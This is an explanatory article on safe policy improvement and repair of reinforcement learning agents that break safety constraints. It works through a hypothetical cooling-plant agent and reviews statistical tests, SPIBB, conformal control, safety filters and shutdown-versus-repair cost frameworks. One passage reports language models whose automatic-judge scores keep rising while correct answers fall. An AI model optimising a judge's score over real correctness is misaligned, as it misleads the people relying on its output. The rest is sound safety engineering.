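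Releasing several small updates can also work better than making one large one. With 200 episodes of Mountain Car, a single update using a bootstrap or t-test reached about 0.6 of the best score. Thomas and colleagues reached scores between 0.7 and 0.86 with the same number of episodes by releasing improvements along the way and using them to collect more data, since each better policy produced data that were more informative about the next.

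### Rare disasters and the rule of three

The invented cooling agent violates its limit on one day in 50, a rate of 0.02. Hoeffding's margin after 1,000 days is almost twice that, so even a candidate that ran for 1,000 days without a violation couldn't pass. For events that either happen or don't, the owner can use a sharper calculation. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

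$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

By the *rule of three*, after $n$ episodes without a violation, the owner can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below $3/n$. After a thousand clean days, the owner can be 95% confident that violations happen on fewer than about one day in 333, which is good enough for this comparison.

The rule is much less helpful for disasters. As in the earlier cooling example, showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without a disaster, or about 47,000 if one occurs. The candidate has to run these episodes itself, because the old policy's clean record is weak evidence of what a different policy would do. A simulator can run 30,000 episodes quickly, but the result then applies to the simulator. Safe policy improvement is therefore a reasonable way to control frequent, moderate violations, but not to rule out rare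 disasters.

### Keeping the old behaviour where data are thin

One response to scarce data is to change the policy only in situations that the logs cover well. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, usually shortened to SPIBB, does this by counting. In the form that *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) gives, the new policy must satisfy

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\quad\text{whenever}\quad N(s,a)<N_{\min}$$

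$N(s,a)$ is the number of times the logs contain action $a$ in state $s$, and $N_{\min}$ is a threshold. Among the policies this rule allows, the algorithm picks the one that does best in a model estimated from the logs.

Suppose the logs contain 200 hot afternoons, with the fans at high speed on 160, medium on 30 and low on 10. With a threshold of 20, the probability of low speed has to stay at 5%. The algorithm can divide the other 95% between high and medium, and will put all of it on medium if that scores better.

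With high probability, the new policy is at most a small amount $\zeta$ worse than the old one. A variant called Soft-SPIBB allows limited changes in situations with little data, and in tests it found better policies while remaining safe. Both versions assume the owner knows the old policy's action probabilities.

SPIBB also preserves the old policy's rare mistakes, which is a drawback for an owner worried about violations. If low fan speed overheats the servers, the new policy will still choose it on 5% of hot afternoons. Counting is also impractical in a plant with dozens of continuous sensors, where exact states rarely recur.

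Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, use disagreement between policies, rather than counts, to decide when to keep the old policy. Their algorithm finds the policy that scores best on part of the data, then collects all the others that score nearly as well. It follows their recommendation when they all agree. If they disagree, the data aren't enough to tell which is right, so the algorithm abstains and the old policy decides.

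Abstaining also makes the final test easier to pass. If the candidate differs from the old policy in only 10% of cases, the other 90% add nothing to the measured difference between them. That difference then varies less, and its margin of error is about a third of what it would be if the policies differed in every case. Sawarni and colleagues generate several candidates that abstain to different degrees, test them in turn on separate data, and release the first that passes. Their experiments used five settings, so they allowed each test a 1% chance of a wrong approval to keep the total within 5%.

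In more than 2,000 simulated trials, the method kept mistaken releases to 5% or less. With at least 1,000 observations, it found improvements more often than two versions of Thomas and colleagues' procedure did, and its improvements were larger. With 500 or fewer observations, a simpler method that never abstains did better. All the trials involved a single choice between two options, such as whether to treat a patient. The experiments did not cover the harder case of an agent that makes hundreds of linked decisions a day.

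### Limiting how far a policy can move

Another approach applies the same limit on change everywhere. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe old policy and a new one that may have had any kind of training, then blend them:

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\propto\min\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s),\ \beta\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\big)$$

The cap $\beta$ limits each action's probability in the blended policy to $\beta$ times its probability in the old policy, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the old policy gives high, medium and low fan speed probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, and the new policy gives them 10%, 40% and 50%. With $\beta=2$, the blended policy gives them about 19%, 77% and 4%. It makes most of the shift from high to medium, a speed the old policy often chose, but very little of the jump to low.

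To set the cap, the method starts with a very small $\beta$, which reproduces the old policy, and raises it step by step. At each step, it estimates the blended policy's risk by reweighting the old policy's records and adding one imaginary record with the worst possible outcome. It stops before this estimate exceeds the owner's tolerance. Because of the imaginary record, a tolerance of 1% requires at least 99 clean records before the method can change the policy, or 990 if the largest weight is ten times the average.

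Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 million records for a margin of 0.01 with ratios of up to 10. The conformal method needs far fewer because its guarantee is weaker. It controls the average risk over all the sets of records that the owner might have collected, but does not give 95% confidence about the policy chosen from this particular set. The bound also includes a term that grows if replacing a single record can change the cap substantially. The exact weights require too much computation, so in practice Prinster and colleagues approximate them.

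In three data-selection tasks with a 20% tolerance for violations, the method kept to the tolerance while prediction errors fell, in some cases below the errors without any control. In a simulated task modelled on the design of biological molecules, more than 80% of an uncontrolled policy's proposals soon became infeasible. The controlled policies stayed close to their chosen tolerance, and those with a tolerance above 60% sometimes found slightly better designs because they wasted fewer attempts. This is useful for laboratory work, where an infeasible design means one failed experiment. But no power plant owner would accept a violation rate of 60%, and these experiments do not show how much improvement would be possible at 1%.

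Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, apply a similar limit to an agent that keeps learning while it acts. The agent trains a *world model*, which is a learned simulator of its surroundings, and uses it to improve the policy. Such a model can be badly wrong about places the agent seldom visits, so each update has to keep the ratio between new and old action probabilities close to 1. The guarantee is

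$$\text{real improvement}\ \ge\ \text{improvement predicted by the model}-\zeta$$

Here $\zeta$ is an allowance for the model's errors, measured on the old policy's data. The ratio must stay below $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At $\gamma=0.99$, an action's probability can rise from 40% to at most about 40.4% in one update.

The allowance can be very large. For episodes of 100 steps, with $\gamma=0.99$ and a reward of at most 1 per step, $\zeta$ is at least 20 even if the model predicts every transition perfectly and is wrong about rewards by only 0.001 on average. The formula could then guarantee an improvement only if the update's predicted gain were more than 20, out of a possible total of 100.

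The practical algorithm discourages large ratios but doesn't forbid them. On 57 Atari games with added randomness, it scored higher overall than standard PPO and an earlier method that also learns a model. This shows that cautious updates don't have to slow learning. But the experiments measured only reward, so they provide no evidence about constraint violations.

### Testing safety separately from reward

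An update tested on a single score that combines savings and violation costs can pass even if it violates the limit more often. Suppose an update saves the cooling plant another $300 a day but raises violations from one day in 50 to one in 40. At $25,000 per violation, the extra violations cost an average of $125 a day. The combined score improves by $175 a day, so the update passes even though violations have risen by a quarter.

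In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Berducci and Grosu (2022) give each safety requirement its own cost and threshold. The cost is 1 when the agent breaks the requirement and 0 otherwise, so the owner only has to be able to detect a violation. In their example, a cart must carry an upright pole past a hanging obstacle without leaving its track or letting the pole fall or hit the obstacle. The agent can reach its target only by tilting the pole to pass underneath, which brings the pole closer to falling. An update should make the agent better at reaching the target without increasing safety violations. Berducci and Grosu prove high-confidence guarantees for their method and report that it works on standard control benchmarks, even with badly chosen training settings.

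Unlike testing several candidates, requiring one candidate to pass several safety tests does not increase the chance of accepting a worse policy. A candidate that is worse on one requirement can enter service only if the test for that requirement wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, good candidates fail more often. A good candidate with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 59% chance of passing them all. Berducci and Grosu mention that realistic driving can involve more than 200 requirements, so testing each one separately could block nearly every update.

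The test should also measure the real outcome rather than the score used to choose the candidate. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that generate several answers and return the one an automatic judge scores highest. On school mathematics problems, the judge's score kept rising as each of three models generated more answers, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. The paper's selection rule uses recorded outcomes and falls back to a single answer unless a lower confidence bound shows an improvement. For a cooling plant, the equivalent is to test against measured temperatures and equipment faults rather than the cost critic's predictions.

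### When the baseline is already unsafe

A candidate can be no worse than the policy in service and still violate its constraint too often. If the cooling agent violates its limit on one day in 10 and its budget allows one in 50, a candidate that does so on one day in 11 can pass with enough data. Thomas and colleagues' procedure lets the user choose the minimum performance, so the owner can instead require the candidate to meet the budget. But if no candidate passes, the procedure leaves the violating policy in control, and the owner needs either a fallback controller while looking for a correction or a repair aimed at the known fault. The conformal method has the same limitation, because its guarantee assumes that the old policy is already within the tolerance.

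A test on average cost can also miss a change for the worse. If Controller B violated the constraint for 300 minutes on its bad days instead of 400, its average would be lower than Controller A's, and it could pass as an improvement. An owner who cares about long violations has to test for them directly, for example by counting any day with more than 30 minutes of violation as a failure.

### Many updates on a changing plant

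Each new test adds another chance of error. The 2015 paper stated that the chance of at least one bad release over any number of updates was at most $2\delta$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to $k\delta$ for $k$ updates. With $\delta$ at 5%, the bound reaches 50% after ten updates and 100% after twenty, when it no longer guarantees anything. Luo and colleagues retrained their cooling models every day, so a 5% test on each new version would have lost its overall guarantee within three weeks.

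To keep the total risk at 5% over 365 updates, the owner can test each one at about 0.014%, which under Hoeffding's inequality takes only about three times as many episodes as a test at 5% would. Each test should also use fresh episodes, which is a harder requirement to meet. In practice, Thomas and colleagues preferred to reuse old test data. This gives later tests more data, but those data have already influenced which policies are being tested. They expected the resulting bias to be small.

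The guarantee also assumes that future conditions resemble those in the logs. Thomas and colleagues say that it becomes approximate if conditions change, and Prinster and colleagues advise recalibrating when the situations an agent meets begin to shift. A cooling plant owner who waits years to collect enough episodes will be testing the candidate partly on data from when the pipes were cleaner and the sensors newer. Recent logs describe the present plant better, but there are fewer of them, so they support only smaller changes.

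Small losses can also accumulate. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) describes an agent that adopts a candidate when the lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance exceeds the estimated performance of the current policy. The candidate then becomes the baseline for the next update. The rule allows no margin for error in the estimate of the current policy, so a worse candidate can pass more easily if that estimate is too low. Methods such as SPIBB permit a small loss at each update by design. If the cooling agent starts with violations on 2% of days and each update can add 0.2 percentage points, ten updates can double the rate to 4%.

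Thomas and colleagues kept the original policy as the baseline in their experiments, which stops losses from accumulating below that policy's performance. A later policy could still lose earlier gains, so they also required its estimated score to be higher than any approved policy's. An owner can test every candidate against both the original policy and the latest one. With the same tolerance of 0.2 points, this keeps the violation rate at or below 2.2% unless a test is wrong or the plant changes.

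## How is an unsafe policy repaired without training a new one?

When an agent already violates a constraint, its owner needs a safer policy to test. *Policy repair* produces one by changing the existing policy as little as possible to remove a known unsafe behaviour. The methods differ mainly in the evidence of the fault they start from, which can be whole episodes, starting conditions that lead to a violation, moments when a safety controller took over, or single inputs that produce a forbidden output.

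### Copying good episodes and avoiding bad ones

In *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023) sort a policy's own episodes by total reward and total cost. An episode is good if its cost is within the limit and its reward reaches a threshold. It is bad if its cost exceeds the limit or its reward falls below a lower threshold. The policy learns to repeat the good episodes and avoid the bad ones, then produces new episodes to sort. The method needs no cost critic, because the total cost of a finished episode is already known.

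In the simplest version, called cloning, training raises the probability of the actions in good episodes and lowers the probability of those in bad ones. The ideal result removes the bad episodes and scales up the good ones in proportion:

$$P_{\text{new}}(\tau)=\frac{P_{\text{old}}(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'\ \text{good}}P_{\text{old}}(\tau')}\ \text{ if }\tau\text{ is good},\qquad P_{\text{new}}(\tau)=0\ \text{ if }\tau\text{ is bad}$$

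Here $P(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy produces episode $\tau$. Hoang and colleagues illustrate this with a small system that has four possible routes:

| Route | Reward | Cost | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

Only Route 1 counts as bad, because its cost is above the limit and its reward is below average. Removing it raises the average reward from 3.5 to 3.6 and lowers the average cost from 1.83 to 1.4. (The paper prints average costs of 2 and 1.6, which would require a cost of 2 at a state where its table lists 1.)

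That policy met its limit from the start. Hoang and colleagues prove that even when the original policy exceeds its limit, the ideal policy will meet it if every episode above the limit counts as bad. This is because the average can't exceed the limit if no remaining episode does.

The guarantee can reduce the reward more than the limit requires. Suppose the limit in the example were an average cost of 1.5. The old policy would violate it, and Routes 1, 2 and 3 would all count as bad. The repaired policy would always take Route 4, with a cost of 1 and a reward of 3. But a policy that split its runs equally between Routes 3 and 4 would also meet the limit, with an average cost of 1.5 and an average reward of 4. The method is therefore better suited to a limit that must hold in every run than to a limit on the average.

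The proof also assumes that some policy gives every bad episode zero probability, which is often unrealistic. Suppose slowing the fans on a hot afternoon is usually safe, but one time in ten a sudden surge in computing load overheats the room. The agent must choose before it knows about the surge, so it can prevent the overheating only by never slowing the fans on hot afternoons. If a surge could overheat the room even at full fan speed, no policy would satisfy the condition.

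The proof covers the cloning version, which either earned little reward or broke the cost limit in tests. Hoang and colleagues have no equivalent proof for SIM, the version that worked. SIM trains a classifier to recognise behaviour typical of bad episodes and uses its output to steer the policy away from that behaviour. The researchers started with policies trained for a cost limit of 28 and repaired them to meet a limit of 18. On six simulated navigation and pushing tasks, SIM met the new limit and earned more reward than the other constrained methods.

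An owner may have records of failures but few of normal operation. A policy that learns only from failures learns what to avoid but not what to do instead. Hoang and colleagues give an example in which a policy avoids the only bad route but shifts most of its probability to a safe route with a low reward, so its average reward falls from nearly 6 to 4. In their simulated tests, SIM also did worse when it learned from only bad or only good episodes than when it learned from both.

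In two tasks, SIM used only labels marking whether each episode had broken the limit, and it turned policies trained without any constraint into safe ones with competitive rewards. Such labels don't have to come from a cost function, so this could help with plants like those in Luo and colleagues' work, where managers could recognise a violation more easily than list every constraint. However, the labels in the experiment were always correct, and a manager reading logs will sometimes mislabel an episode.

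SIM also needs good episodes to copy. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that it won't work if a strict limit makes safe episodes hard to produce. An agent that overheats the plant every day therefore needs a different repair, or at least some records from a safer controller.

### Searching for failures

The counterexample-guided procedure that Boetius and Leue propose looks for failures instead of waiting for them to appear in the logs. It uses a *safety critic*, a kind of cost critic that predicts the smallest safety margin in the rest of a run. If the temperature limit is 27°C, a run that peaks at 26.4°C has a margin of 0.6, and one that peaks at 27.5°C has a margin of −0.5. The procedure works as follows:

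1. Search for starting states from which the policy breaks the limit, and add them to a list.
2. Correct the critic until it predicts a negative margin for every listed state that still leads to a violation.
3. Change the policy to earn as much reward as possible while the critic predicts no negative margin for any listed state.
4. Run the policy from the listed states again, and return to step 2 if any still fail.
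5. Otherwise search for new failures, and stop when there are none.

The repair has to correct the critic as well as the policy, because a critic that wrongly predicts a safe run provides no signal for changing the policy. Checking every small policy change in a simulator would make the critic unnecessary, but it would take too much computation.

The procedure can return the policy to its original unsafe behaviour. Once the policy has changed, the critic trains on the new policy's failures and may no longer predict danger from the original behaviour. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the old unsafe episodes in the critic's training data to prevent this.

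The search tool determines what the owner can conclude at the end. A *falsifier* reports only real failures but may miss some. A *verifier* always finds a failure if one exists, so an unsuccessful search proves that the policy is safe, but only in the model of the plant that the verifier used. Boetius and Leue also assume that an action in a given state always has the same result, which is not true of a cooling plant with changing weather and computing load.

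### Learning from a safety controller

If a safety controller takes over whenever it predicts danger, each takeover is an example of what the policy should have done. Zhou and colleagues repair the policy with these examples. In the simple version, they run the policy and the safety controller together, train the policy to imitate the combined behaviour, and repeat until the takeovers stop. The repair requires neither the original training data nor the reward function.

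Imitating the safety controller can make the policy worse at its task. Zhou and colleagues assume that the original policy was the best possible for the task and that poor performance costs at most 1 per step. The extra cost of the combined behaviour over $H$ steps is then at most

$$\epsilon_1 H+\epsilon_2(H-1)+\epsilon_3\frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

where $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$ are the probabilities of at least one, two and three takeovers in a run. For runs of 100 steps with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 0.1%, the three terms are about 5, 1 and 5. Runs with three or more takeovers add as much to the bound as the first term does, although they are only a fiftieth as common as runs with any takeover.

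To limit this loss, Zhou and colleagues developed a minimal repair. It takes the safe runs from the simple version and calculates small changes that bring them closer to what the original policy would have done, without breaking the safety limit. The policy then trains on the adjusted runs. These steps repeat until the policy stops getting closer to the original.

A test of both repairs used the Mountain Car problem, with an added rule that the car must not reach the top too fast. The original policy, trained by reinforcement learning, took 83.8 steps on average and broke the rule. The simple repair took 89.3 steps and the minimal repair 84.9. The minimal repair therefore made the policy safe with about a fifth of the simple repair's slowdown.

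The other test was in a driving simulator. A policy that had learned from human driving kept a car in its lane at 8 metres per second until Zhou and colleagues added a patch of ice to a roundabout. The car had to return to its lane within five seconds of leaving it.

| Controller on the icy road | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
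| Original policy | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Original policy with safety controller | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 |
| Simple repair | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Minimal repair | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 |

The original policy skidded out of the lane and stayed out, while the other three got back in. The minimal repair stayed closer to the centre than the safety controller whose interventions it had learned from, and it ran much faster. The safety controller took 0.39 seconds on average to calculate an action, but the car needed one every 0.03 seconds, so the controller was too slow for a real car and could only be used in a simulator that can be paused.

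The evidence that the takeovers had stopped is weak, because each round of repair used only 20 runs for Mountain Car and 10 for driving. If none of 20 independent runs needs a takeover, the owner can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of runs would need one. With 10 runs, that limit is about 26%.

### Solving for new weights

The methods described so far retrain the policy and then check whether it has improved. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, instead treat safety as a condition that the new network must satisfy. Their policy controls the ankle of a robotic lower-leg prosthesis by calculating the ankle's target angle from sensors on the leg.

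The repair starts with a set of recorded inputs, including some for which the policy gives a forbidden angle. A solver then looks for new weights in one layer of the network, leaving all the other layers unchanged:

$$\min\ \sum_n\lVert \pi_{\text{new}}(x_n)-t_n\rVert^2+\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_{\text{new}}(x_n)\text{ obeys the rule for every repair input }x_n$$

Here $t_n$ is the angle that the policy originally learned to produce for input $x_n$, and $\delta$ is the largest change to any weight. The first term preserves the policy's performance, and the second keeps the weights close to their old values. Both are needed, because a small change in weights can cause a large change in behaviour. If the solver finds a solution, every repair input obeys the rule, whereas ordinary training might allow a few violations in return for better performance.

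Sometimes no change to a given layer can satisfy the constraint. Majd and colleagues tested a limit on the angle, a limit on how fast it could change, and a rule against certain combinations of thigh and ankle angle. For the last two, changing only the final layer was not enough, so they had to repair an earlier one. Repair also takes longer for larger networks. It took a few minutes on average with 32 units per layer, but up to ten hours with 256.

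The guarantee covers only the inputs in the repair set. To extend it, *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2023) adds a verifier that searches near those inputs for new violations and returns them to the solver. After the second round, 88% of the tested inputs were safe against any disturbance up to a fixed size, and after the third round all were. The guarantee still did not cover inputs further away.

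The rules also apply only to the network's outputs, so they can limit fan speed but not room temperature, which also depends on the plant. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024) address this in *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* by adding a model that predicts the result of each action. Their method, SARP, adjusts the policy until the predicted results satisfy the rule. It can change several layers at once, but its guarantee depends on the model's predictions.

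SARP repaired a policy that a simulated hospital robot had learned from joystick demonstrations. The repair raised the share of safe samples from 74.4% to 97.8%, and the share of trips that reached their goal from 68.7% to 98.1%. With the same three hours of simulation, constrained policy optimisation achieved similar or slightly better safety but reached the goal in only about 75% of trips. It needed 18 to 25 hours to exceed 90%, and was then slightly safer than SARP.

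### Correcting actions without changing the policy

Some owners can't change the network, perhaps because a supplier provides it as a sealed product. *MORTAR* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is a kind of safety filter that leaves the policy as it is and corrects its actions while it runs.

MORTAR first runs the policy with random changes to its actions, to produce both safe and unsafe episodes. It scores each episode, positive if the episode met the safety rule and negative if it didn't. A small network then learns to predict the score from a state and a proposed action. Once the policy is deployed, if the predicted score for an action is below a threshold, MORTAR searches for a change to the action that raises the score. It looks for a good score rather than the highest possible one, because the safest action may be to do nothing useful.

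Wang and colleagues tested MORTAR with ten reinforcement learning controllers on five control systems, in more than 300 runs. They report that controllers completed more tasks within the safety rules with MORTAR than with a common method of correcting actions, and that MORTAR required little extra computation.

The main weakness is probably the way MORTAR labels its training data. Every action in an episode gets the score of the whole episode. If a cooling agent makes 200 sensible decisions and one bad one, the predictor learns from 201 actions with a negative score. With enough episodes, the sensible actions should also appear in safe runs, but rare situations may not occur in enough episodes for this to happen. The random changes also make the plant less safe during data collection, so an owner would want to collect the data in a simulator.

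If somebody removes the filter or it stops working, the violations return.

### Does repair preserve what already worked?

A repair changes weights that the network also uses in situations where it was already safe. Majd and colleagues measured the side effects by applying four methods to the prosthesis policy. They used 150 inputs for their own repair and 2,000 others for testing. Fine-tuning continues training on corrected examples of the violations, while retraining starts again with those examples added. REASSURE, an earlier repair method, adds a patch to the network for each faulty region. In each cell, the first figure is the share of violations that the method corrected, and the second is the share of test inputs that were safe before the repair and unsafe after it.

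| Rule | Layer-wise repair | Fine-tuning | Retraining | REASSURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on angle | 99% / 0.09% | 97% / 0.95% | 98% / 0.65% | 97% / 0% |
| Limit on rate of change | 98% / 0.19% | 88% / 2.47% | 98% / 0.28% | 19% / 85% |
| Forbidden combinations | 93% / 0.11% | 72% / 0.27% | 76% / 0.12% | No solution |

Layer-wise repair did best overall, but it clearly outperformed retraining only on forbidden combinations. REASSURE caused no new faults under one constraint and a great many under another, so a method's success with one constraint is weak evidence that it will work with another.

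Even the small percentages may matter. The leg sensors took 100 readings a second. If the controller acted at that rate and received the same mix of inputs as in the test, a new-fault rate of 0.19% would mean a new fault about every five seconds. Most would probably be harmless, since the repaired policy's violations were very small, but an owner with a hard constraint would still need a safety filter.

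Recorded inputs also can't show everything a repair will change, because a repaired policy acts differently and so reaches situations that the old one did not. A repair can also cause errors in conditions that the old policy handled well. When Zhou and colleagues removed the ice in the driving test, the car with the simple repair cut across the inside edge of the lane, apparently because it had learned to steer inwards at that point whether or not it was skidding. The car with the minimal repair stayed in its lane. The simple repair's error differs from the forgetting that occurs when a policy adapts to changed conditions, because here the road had returned to normal. An owner should therefore test a repair both in the conditions where the old policy failed and in the ordinary conditions that it handled well.

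A later update can undo a repair if the owner judges the update only by efficiency. In the Mountain Car test, the unsafe policy was 1.1 steps faster than the minimal repair, so an owner comparing only step counts would choose the unsafe one. Boetius and Leue's idea of keeping old failures also helps here. The owner can keep every input or starting state that revealed a fault, and require each later update to handle all of them safely and pass the usual statistical tests before release.

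### Tests on physical machines

Majd and colleagues tested layer-wise repair on a real prosthesis. A healthy volunteer wore it on a frame attached to the lower leg and walked for ten minutes with policies repaired to limit the ankle's angle and its rate of change. Both limits held, even for inputs unlike those in the repair set. This is encouraging because the device's extra weight made the volunteer's gait differ from the one the policy had learned. However, the test allowed a wider range of angles than the simulations did, which made that limit easier to meet, and it did not include the rule on forbidden combinations. Majd and colleagues also report that a policy repaired with SARP met its safety constraints on a physical prosthesis.

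The evidence for the other methods is further from deployment. SIM and both of Zhou and colleagues' repairs were tested in simulation, and Boetius and Leue present an algorithm without experiments. The prosthesis policies were trained to imitate human walking rather than by reinforcement learning. An agent trained for reward may have learned to operate close to its safety limit, and moving it away from that limit may reduce performance more than correcting a few bad ankle angles does.

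## Which response does the least harm?

An owner whose agent has violated a constraint can leave it running unchanged, shut it down, replace its policy, or improve the policy in small tested steps. The response with the best average result may not have the lowest chance of a catastrophe, and in the cooling example it does not.

### Four responses over 90 days

The figures here are invented, and gains are relative to running the plant on the fallback controller. As before, the cooling agent saves $2,000 a day and violates its limit on one day in 50. Each violation costs $25,000 on average, including a one in 200 chance of a $4 million outage.

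To replace the policy, the owner runs the plant on the fallback controller for 60 days while engineers train a new policy for $50,000. This is quicker and cheaper than the replacement priced earlier, but the new policy gets less testing and violates the limit on one day in 25. A repair costs $30,000 and makes the agent more cautious, so the agent saves only $1,500 a day but violates the limit on one day in 500. The comparison assumes that the repair takes effect at once and that handovers are free.

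| Response | Calculation | Net gain | Chance that the agent causes an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged operation | 90 × $1,500 | +$135,000 | 0.9% |
| Shutdown | 90 days on the fallback | $0 | 0% |
| Replacement | 30 × $1,000 − $50,000 | −$20,000 | 0.6% |
| Repair | 90 × $1,450 − $30,000 | +$100,500 | 0.09% |

Doing nothing has the best average result, even with the expected cost of outages included. A company with many plants and large reserves could defend that choice if it alone bore the losses. But if the owner caps the chance of an outage at 0.1% over the 90 days, only repair and shutdown meet that limit, and repair earns more.

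The cap costs the owner $34,500 more than unchanged operation, which is a small difference given how little the owner knows about outages. Repair would also be the best option on average if an outage cost more than about $8.3 million, or if one violation in 97 caused an outage instead of one in 200.

The choice also depends on whether the cap covers all outages or only those the agent causes. Shutdown has a 0% chance of an outage in the table because the agent can't cause one while it is off. If the fallback controller causes an outage on one day in 50,000, as in the earlier example, the plant still has a 0.18% chance of one over 90 days. A cap on all outages would rule out shutdown and leave only repair. An owner who cares about outages whatever their cause should cap all of them and judge the fallback by the same standard.

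### How certain the repair has to be

If the repair only halves the violations, to one day in 100, it still gains $82,500 on average, but the chance of an outage is 0.45%. If the chance of the agent causing an outage is capped at 0.1%, shutdown is then the best remaining choice. To meet that cap, the repaired agent could violate its limit on at most about one day in 450.

The owner won't know in advance which kind of repair this is. If the repair will either work as planned or only halve the violations, the owner has to be at least 97% sure it will work as planned to keep the overall chance below 0.1%.

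Confirming a rate of one in 500 at the plant itself takes about 1,500 days without a violation, or more than four years. A hundred plants could collect that many days in 15, though plants in the same heatwave are not independent tests. An owner with one plant has to rely on logs or a simulator, which have the weaknesses already described.

The number of violations can also be a misleading measure of outage risk. A repair might remove nine violations in ten but only half of those severe enough to cause an outage. The agent would then meet its target of one violation in 500 days, but the chance of an outage would still be 0.45%. Tests of a repair should therefore concentrate on the situations that lead to outages, such as a hot afternoon with a surge in computing load.

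### What changes over a longer period

Replacement does badly over 90 days because the plant spends 60 of them on the fallback. It overtakes shutdown after 110 days, but it never catches up with repair if the new policy keeps violating its limit on one day in 25, because it then earns only $1,000 a day, compared with $1,450 for repair.

But if engineers can correct the new policy's early faults so that it violates its limit on only one day in 500 from day 91, it earns $1,950 a day. It then overtakes the repaired policy after about 11 months and unchanged operation after about 14 months. A longer horizon therefore favours replacement only if the new policy becomes clearly better than the repaired one.

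Some owners don't know how long they will need the agent, perhaps because the plant may close. Zhao and colleagues describe a classic problem with the same structure, in which a skier can rent skis by the day or buy a pair without knowing how long the season will last. The standard answer is to rent until the total rent nearly equals the purchase price, and then buy. This never costs more than twice the best choice in hindsight, and no fixed rule can guarantee better without a forecast.

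When a cooling agent is already off, the owner loses $1,450 for each day the plant runs on the fallback instead of a repaired agent. The repair costs $30,000, so the rule is to wait 20 days and then pay for it. If the plant closes the day after the owner pays, the total loss is $59,000, compared with $30,000 for the best choice in hindsight.

An owner with a forecast can act sooner. Zhao and colleagues include a rule under which the skier buys earlier the more they trust a forecast of a long season. With moderate trust, the cooling plant's owner would pay for the repair on day 11, which reduces the loss to $44,500 if the forecast is right. If the forecast is wrong and the plant closes that day, the owner loses almost three times as much as under the best choice.

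### Published decision frameworks

The procedure used above, which applies the cap first and then compares average gains, closely matches a framework for language-model systems. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, score a system $s$ by its net value:

$$\text{RADE}(s)=U-\lambda\Big(C_{\text{infer}}+C_{\text{retry}}+C_{\text{review}}+\sum_k p_k L_k\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_k\le\epsilon_k\ \text{for critical failures}$$

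$U$ is the value of the requests the system completes correctly. The costs in the brackets cover computing, repeated attempts, human review and failures. For each type of failure with a defensible price, $p_k$ is the probability per request and $L_k$ is the damage. The factor $\lambda$ converts costs into units of value and is 1 when both are in dollars.

The sum excludes failures without a defensible price, such as a severe clinical error. Each has only a cap, $\epsilon_k$, and no gain elsewhere can make up for exceeding it. A failure can also have both a price and a cap, which suits the $4 million outage.

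Abbas and colleagues subtract cost from value rather than dividing value by cost, because a system that does very little can score well on a ratio if it costs very little to run. In their example, each correct answer is worth $1. One system completes 20% of requests at a cost of 1 cent per request, and another completes 90% at 10 cents. The first has the higher ratio of value to cost (20 versus 9), but the second has the higher net value per request (80 cents versus 19 cents). An owner who ranked responses by violations per dollar spent could make the same mistake, since a shutdown costs little but gives up all the agent's savings.

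The framework still needs good estimates of rare failures. Its caps also apply to each request, so the owner has to account for how many requests the agent handles. With 100,000 requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million means about one failure every ten days.

For systems whose surroundings change, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, automate the choice of response. Their supervisor watches a deployed prediction model for signs of change and estimates what kind of change is most likely. It also takes a random sample of $n$ recent cases, obtains the correct answers, and calculates an upper limit on the current error rate:

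$$U_t=\hat R_t+\text{rad}(n,\delta)$$

$\hat R_t$ is the error rate in the sample, and the second term is a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. If $U_t$ is at or below a chosen threshold, the supervisor allows only corrections that need few resources, such as recalibration. If $U_t$ is above it, a fallback takes over and the supervisor moves on to rollback or retraining. The supervisor can request only a limited number of answers, and it must wait before retraining or rolling back again.

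With probability $1-\delta$, the upper limit on the error rate is never below the true rate, so an unsafe model does not stay in control unnoticed. Lamaakal and colleagues report almost no safety violations, with moderate overhead, on two image datasets and an artificial data stream.

A cooling agent would be harder to supervise this way. A prediction model can keep making predictions for people to check while the fallback handles the cases, but a cooling agent produces no new temperatures while it is off. With a threshold of one violation in 500 days, the upper limit on the agent's violation rate would also stay too high until it had run for about 1,500 days without a violation, which it could not do while the supervisor kept it off the plant. The method therefore suits frequent errors that people can check easily, but assessing the risk of a rare outage requires other evidence.

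### How OpenAI responded in 2026

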